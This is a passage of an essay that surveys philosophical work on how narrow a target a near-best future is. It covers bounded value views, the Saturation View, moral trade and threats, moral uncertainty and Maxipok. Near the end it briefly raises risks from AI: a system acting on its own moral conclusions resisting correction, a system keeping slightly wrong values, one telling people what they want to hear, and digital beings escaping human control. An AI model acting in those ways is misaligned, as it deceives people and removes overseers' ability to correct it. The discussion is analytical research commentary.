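A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* suggested a bounded view without scale tipping. For worlds with positive value, the value would be

V = average welfare × g(number of individuals)

where g rises more and more slowly towards a ceiling. One more happy galaxy among countless others would hardly change either the average or the number of people, so it could not turn a worthless future into a eutopia. MacAskill agreed that this avoids scale tipping and replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed such a "variable-value" view. He had three other objections: the value of what we do would depend on unaffected people elsewhere, near-term extinction would probably come out as very good in expectation, and the view would be linear in practice unless it valued only the difference humanity makes.

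Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, proved a result that supports this last objection. They consider a large background population that exists whatever we do. If Z background individuals have average welfare c, and we add n people with average welfare w, the new average is

c + n(w − c) / (Z + n)

When Z is much larger than n, the change is almost proportional to n(w − c), so each added person counts for the amount by which their welfare exceeds c. This matches a critical-level view, which is linear. Variable-value views give the same result, because g is already close to its ceiling.

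Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is much larger than the present human population, since it includes animals and everyone who has already lived. But a civilisation of 10^22 star systems would be a small addition only if the background were far larger still, which again probably requires aliens.

The proposal may not be easygoing even as a difference-making view. Once the population is large, value rises in proportion to average welfare. If lives in the best feasible future were ten times as good as those in common-sense utopia, common-sense utopia would have at most a tenth of that future's value. The width of the target would again depend on how much better the best possible lives are than the likely ones.

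### The Saturation View

In April 2026 MacAskill published a draft of the Saturation View, a theory he developed with Tarsney. On this theory, value is bounded but the target is still narrow. He begins with two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good and very different lives. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but they are all exact copies of the best-off person in Variety.

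Most theories of population ethics imply that Homogeneity is better than Variety. Raising everyone in Variety to the welfare of the best-off person would be better for many people and worse for nobody. The result would have the same welfare levels as Homogeneity, so a theory that ranks futures only by their welfare levels must rank it equal to Homogeneity. MacAskill finds it hard to believe that the best future could be one life repeated as often as physics allows.

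On the Saturation View, possible experiences occupy a space in which similar ones lie close together. Each good experience adds value at its own location and in a small area around it. Each further experience in the same area adds less than the last, and the value at any location has an upper limit. The value of a world is the total from good experiences minus a similar total for bad ones. A second copy of a blissful experience is worth almost as much as the first, and copies lose most of their value only when there are enormous numbers of them.

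MacAskill's toy version has a grid of nine cells, each worth at most 1. Endless copies of one experience can add value to at most six cells, so a world made up of them is worth less than 6, while a varied world can approach 9. A world worth six ninths of the maximum would still be mostly great. But in the full theory, any one type of experience adds value to only a tiny part of the landscape that the grid represents, and MacAskill thinks a realistic grid would need at least trillions of trillions of cells.

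In a reply to readers, MacAskill wrote that eutopia is "a very narrow target" if this view is roughly right. A future might contain only joyful and very diverse lives, but if they were all descended from or inspired by human life, they might cover only a small part of the landscape. If they covered 1% of its value, adding more of them could not raise the future above 1% of the maximum. The loss comes from experiences that nobody has, so people in that future might not notice it.

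How narrow the target is therefore depends on how much of the landscape human-like lives cover. MacAskill says the sizes and distances in the landscape may just be whatever gives the most plausible moral verdicts, so they are not independent evidence that human-like lives cover little of it. In the comments on Forethought's newsletter, one reader imagined a single life that included friendship, scholarship, art, athletics and every other major kind of good experience. Copies of that life might cover most of what matters on a coarse map, but the reader worried that a very fine map would make novelty valuable for its own sake.

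MacAskill thinks very bad worlds are the biggest problem for the view. If the badness of suffering also levels off, then in a world that already contains enough suffering, adding one barely good life could outweigh adding a vast amount of similar suffering.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to the starting point. He argued that moving from Homogeneity to Variety would make some people's lives worse, and that "absolutely no one benefits from this variety". He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that what matters about a utopia is how good it is to live in, rather than how interesting it is to look at.

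MacAskill replied that the value of variety lies in the pattern of the world as a whole. If a change can be an improvement only if someone benefits, then nature, art and knowledge cannot be valuable in themselves either. He also compared the choice between worlds to a choice within one life. Most people would prefer a long life of many different wonderful experiences to endless repetition of their best moment, even if they could never get bored. Some moments in the varied life would be less good than that best moment, but the life as a whole would be better.

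The first reply won't persuade someone who already thinks that nothing is good unless it is good for somebody. The second is incomplete, because a person who chooses a varied life lives all of it, while nobody lives all the lives in Variety. MacAskill tries to address this by suggesting that the boundaries between people may not matter morally, but many people would reject that suggestion.

Even if Thornley is right, eutopia is not necessarily easier to reach. On the total view, Homogeneity is better than Variety because it contains more welfare, and the best future might have to consist almost entirely of copies of one kind of life.

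## What the argument means for research priorities

Humanity could still reach a mostly-great future even if such futures are a narrow target. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Wings also evolved more than once without anyone aiming at flight. Moorhouse and MacAskill make this comparison in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* and ask whether anything could guide the future in a similar way. If people will reach a mostly-great future on their own, the main task is to make sure they survive long enough to do so.

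In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill in effect put Flourishing below 1%. Some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. This estimate is one philosopher's judgement and assumes that humanity survives. It is an average over many futures, so it isn't the probability of a mostly-great one.

### Would people come to agree on what is good?

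The most hopeful possibility is that most people with power come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would happen even under good conditions with no early lock-in. People today agree about health, wealth and freedom largely because these help with almost any goal, so the agreement may not last once people have plenty of all three. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views could move much further apart as they do more.

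If moral realism is true, there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, and better reasoning could lead people to the same beliefs. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think the correct view would probably strike most people as weird or even alien, and people might not act on it. If moral beliefs don't motivate by themselves, people could accept the truth and carry on as before, just as many people believe they should give more to charity but don't. If moral beliefs do motivate people, those who like their current goals have a reason to avoid learning the truth.

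If anti-realism is true, the "correct" view for each person may be whatever they would prefer after ideal reflection. People would then be more willing to follow it, but different people could reach different views. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of the vast range of possible experiences are best. Shared human preferences give little guidance about experiences that no human has had. If the target is narrow, a small disagreement could mean that each of them loses most of the value, as they judge it.

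Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but only people who wanted their values questioned would ask for that. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook. Great wealth might also help, because people who already have every comfort could spend the rest on moral goals, but some might just want more galaxies, as collectors want more stamps. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but give away only about $50 billion a year.

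One reader of MacAskill's later work was more hopeful about people who want whatever is actually best. If they are unsure what that is, they could pool their evidence and arrive at similar probabilities for each moral theory. But the theorems behind this idea assume that people share the same prior probabilities, and the anti-realist argument gives reasons to doubt that they would.

### Trade between groups, and threats

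Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly-great future is more likely to come about through trade. Even if only a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, holds the correct view and acts on it, they could get most of what they want by trading with people who want different things. Suppose most people would be content with common-sense utopia and a few are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and the total utilitarians could take every other galaxy, and both would get almost everything they hoped for. Groups can also share the same resources. For example, hedonists and people who value wisdom could agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise.

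Trade works less well between two groups with linear views, because each wants as many resources as possible for its own very specific purpose. Similar values can even make a bargain harder. Two groups that care only about worship, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he hands over resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the world is worse by his values than if she had never existed. If he gives in, he has fewer resources for what he values. People with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources this way even if nobody carried out a threat.

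How much damage threats would do depends on how goods and bads combine. *Convergence and Compromise* reaches roughly these verdicts on whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future:

| If the correct view is | and people carry out some threats | and society prevents such threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, joint aggregation, bads not much weightier than goods | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, joint aggregation, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Likely |
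| Bounded, separate aggregation | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear | Unlikely, unless it combines unusually well with other views | Unlikely, with the same exception |

Preventing threats therefore looks valuable on several views, but Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied the problem closely, and they are unsure whether a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone. There is little public research on the problem, partly because discussing threats can make them more likely. Trade can also fail without threats. If very few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the correct view, and a majority could ban something that only a minority values.

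### Choosing between safety and upside

Someone who doesn't know which moral view is correct still has to decide what to do. Forethought's "No Easy Eutopia" gives an example with three utilitarian views, each with a probability of one third. On one view, value has no limit in either direction. On another, both goodness and badness have a limit. On the last, goodness has a limit but badness doesn't. There are two options:

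- The safety-focused option gives a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction.
- The upside-focused option gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

The obvious method is to set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view, then average across the views. Common-sense utopia is then worth 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on the other two. The worst feasible future is worth −10,000 on the view that only goodness has a limit, and −1 on the other two. The table uses these figures and assumes that "eutopia" means the best feasible future and "dystopia" the worst. The totals are a new calculation.

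| View | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Bounded above only | 0.77 | −999.3 |
| Average | 0.53 | −333 |

The upside-focused option is much better on the unbounded view, but far worse than extinction when its value is averaged across views. Almost all of the difference comes from the value of its 10% chance of dystopia under a single view. If that were a 10% chance of extinction instead, the upside-focused option would be worth 0.7 on every view and would be the better option. Adding about a one-in-20,000 chance of dystopia would then cancel its lead.

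Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this way of putting the views on a common scale because it has the absurd result that a view can lose weight when there turns out to be more to gain. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this method would then have had to cut the unbounded view's weight in decisions about options of a known size to less than a billionth of what it had been.

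Variance normalisation instead adjusts the views so that they all have the same spread of values across possible outcomes. In the essay's example, this makes the two options almost equally good, with the safety-focused option slightly better. Another approach compares views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view that limits only goodness treat suffering in the same way, so it is natural to give the worst future the same value on both. With the figures above, doing so multiplies every value on the unbounded view by 10,000. The averages become about 1,667 for the upside-focused option and 167 for the safety-focused one.

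Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future should count as larger on unbounded views than on bounded ones. Unbounded views, which are fussy, would then have the most influence on choices between options that are all better than extinction. This doesn't settle the example, since one of its options includes dystopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention an argument for giving unbounded views less influence. Before learning what the universe is like, a person with an unbounded view would want the most influence in worlds where far more value is possible, perhaps an infinite amount, and would accept very little in ours.

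### The case against Maxipok

Many people who care about the long-run future have followed a rule that Bostrom called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe could be extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue against the rule by splitting an action's impact in two:

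impact of x = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

Here x is the action and b is a baseline in which the same time or money goes to waste. Pₓ and P_b are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe under x and b, and Kₓ and K_b are the corresponding expected values of the future if humanity avoids it. The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second term, which Maxipok leaves out, is the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe occurs.

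In their example, terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and governments are considering a strong world government. It would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, which would make the future 5% less valuable. If K_b is 1, the impact is

(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Following maxipok would mean choosing the world government even though it makes the expected future worse. But with the same 5% loss, the world government would be worth having if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

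MacAskill and Assadi argue that a narrow target need not support Maxipok. Even if only the very best uses of resources are worth much, different groups may divide up space, so a future could fall between close to worthless and close to the best, with room to improve. On a linear view, if a group controls 30% of all resources and makes the best use of them, the future has at least 30% of the possible value. Raising the group's share to 31% would be an improvement that prevents no catastrophe.

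Such improvements matter in the long run only if they last. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. An advanced AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely, restoring itself from stored copies if its goals began to change. An early division of space may last too, because star systems could be easy to defend.

One reader of a forum summary objected that Maxipok was only ever a rule of thumb, as Bostrom himself had said. The reader argued that a rule of thumb should be judged by whether it is good advice more often than the alternatives are, so a case in which it fails does not show that people should abandon it. The reader thought MacAskill and Assadi had not shown that their alternative would do better. The reader also suggested that most kinds of lock-in that lead away from the best futures would lose over 90% of the value, so they would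 count as existential catastrophes and people following Maxipok would already try to prevent them. Another reader pointed out that rival governments can agree not to end the world much more easily than they can agree on which values to lock in.

The world-government example is a good reason to allow exceptions to Maxipok, but a weaker reason to move effort away from preventing catastrophes. The case for moving effort depends on whether people can find other actions that reliably improve the future.

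### Does it help to fix one thing?

In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the researcher Carl Shulman raised a problem with trying to improve the future one factor at a time. If the future's value is the product of many factors, most of the possible value is missing, but fixing one factor recovers little of it because the others are still wrong. Raising the future's value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the best possible, for example, is a tenfold improvement but a tiny absolute gain. Shulman thought that far more was at stake in worlds where wealth, better reasoning and bargaining would lead people to get things right. In those worlds, the most valuable work is to prevent a disruption such as a permanent dictatorship with terrible values.

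MacAskill replied that the objection works if there are 100 factors, but perhaps not if there are five. In the essay's toy model, guaranteeing a perfect score on one factor doubles the average value of the future. With five factors, the average rises from 1/32 to 1/16, which is a large gain, but with 100 factors it stays negligible. MacAskill added that people could focus on worlds where society has got every factor but one right, or look for actions that improve all the factors together.

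MacAskill also distinguished two reasons why a good future might be easy to reach. One is that people would converge on the correct view, and here he agreed with Shulman. The other is that value has a low upper limit. In that case, Shulman's argument relies on the assumption that as much is at stake as if value were unbounded. That assumption comes from assigning the best future a value of 1 on every view, which MacAskill considers a serious mistake.

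*Convergence and Compromise* uses similar reasoning against seeking personal power. In a world with no moral convergence, a person might hold a billionth of all power, and the future might be on course for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if that person held all the power. Increasing their power a hundredfold would raise the future's value to a millionth of that amount. In a world with broad convergence, where Flourishing is 10%, the same person would do as much good by raising humanity's chance of survival by one part in 100,000. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a lifetime of work could achieve more than that.

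So Shulman and MacAskill largely agree on where to concentrate. But if people in these worlds would reach a near-best future anyway, much of the work is keeping them safe. This is closer to the traditional focus on catastrophe than one might expect from the low figure for Flourishing.

### Steering without knowing the destination

Some critics doubt that anyone should aim at a near-best future. In the 2026 *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, the reader who wanted to improve the ship accepted that the target is narrow. Since Moorhouse and MacAskill think people will probably miss it, the reader asked why society should not aim for a very good future that is easier to reach and more secure. Moorhouse answered that making great futures likelier is only a useful guide to what has the highest expected value. He hoped the two approaches would mostly lead to the same actions, since a concentration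 of power looks bad on both. The reader replied that they can conflict, because the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the best outcome.

The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes a deeper objection. It mainly criticizes MacAskill's Saturation View, but it rejects any attempt by a theorist to work out the best future in advance. It draws on John Stuart Mill, who thought people learn which lives are worth living through "experiments in living", and on Karl Popper, who argued that nobody can predict what future people will discover. Much of the relevant knowledge is scattered among families, trades and communities, and some exists only in what people do, so on this account a planner cannot collect it all and calculate an answer.

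MacAskill accepts much of this. He thinks people today should assume they have almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming for *viatopia*, a state from which society can guide itself to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In viatopia, existential risk would probably be very low, many moral outlooks could flourish, many possible futures would remain open, and people would make major decisions through careful reflection. One proposal is a "long reflection", a safe and unhurried period in which people work out what to do with their resources. Another is a "grand bargain" that divides the universe between value systems.

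Viatopia answers the objection that "No Easy Eutopia" needs a blueprint, and it gives people who want to improve society's ability to reach a good future something definite to work on. But the Cosmos Institute still disagrees with MacAskill about reflection. It thinks that people create value by working out for themselves what is worth caring about, while he treats reflection mainly as a way to find the best future. It is also hard to tell whether a society has reached viatopia without some idea of which kinds of reflection lead to good conclusions, because a free and thoughtful society might still converge on a mistake.

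### What researchers would have to find out

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) sets out a research agenda based on these ideas. Its most basic questions are how likely lock-in is in the coming century, what would cause it, and which decisions would have permanent effects. If early decisions are likely to last, it may be worth delaying them or giving them an end date. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Countries started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. Researchers would need to find out whether similar time limits could survive once one side had a strong interest in removing them.

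Another line of work is on the character of AI systems. The interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* describes it as eventually "the personality of most of the world's workforce". MacAskill suggests that AI systems might need to be uncertain about morality and to want whatever is actually good. A system that reasons well about morality could correct its mistakes, while one with slightly wrong values would probably try to keep them. But a system that acts on its own moral conclusions may be less willing to let people correct it, so researchers would have to learn how much less safe this makes it. They would also need a way to train and test moral reasoning. Moorhouse points out that this is difficult because people disagree about what good moral reasoning is, and a system might learn to tell them what they want to hear.

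Research on the rights of digital beings would have to cover more than whether they are conscious and can suffer. MacAskill wants more work on whether they should own property, sell their labour or vote. Timing also matters. Giving AI systems too many rights too early could make it easier for them to escape human control, but people who profit from owning them may later refuse to give up that ownership.

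Space governance concerns who should get the resources beyond Earth, and whether anything can stop the first country or company to arrive from keeping them. Moorhouse wrote in 2026 that Forethought was running a research programme on space. He doesn't expect binding treaties to hold, so the programme would have to find other policies that could make a difference. He also said he doesn't currently think space governance should be effective altruism's next big cause.

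Forethought lists a February 2026 essay by William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor on moral public goods, which are outcomes that many people value for moral reasons, whoever pays for them. If a thousand people each value such an outcome at a hundredth of its cost, none of them will pay for it alone, even though together they value it at ten times its cost. Researchers would need to find out how much people's moral goals overlap and which institutions would get people to contribute.

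MacAskill warns that many of the ideas in *How to Make the Future Better* may turn out to be misguided or even harmful. He calls tractability the strongest argument against working on Flourishing, and for that reason claims only that this work is about as important as preventing catastrophe. On his illustrative figures, closing even a small part of the gap in Flourishing would do a great deal of good, but *How to Make the Future Better* does not estimate how much of the gap any of its proposals would close.
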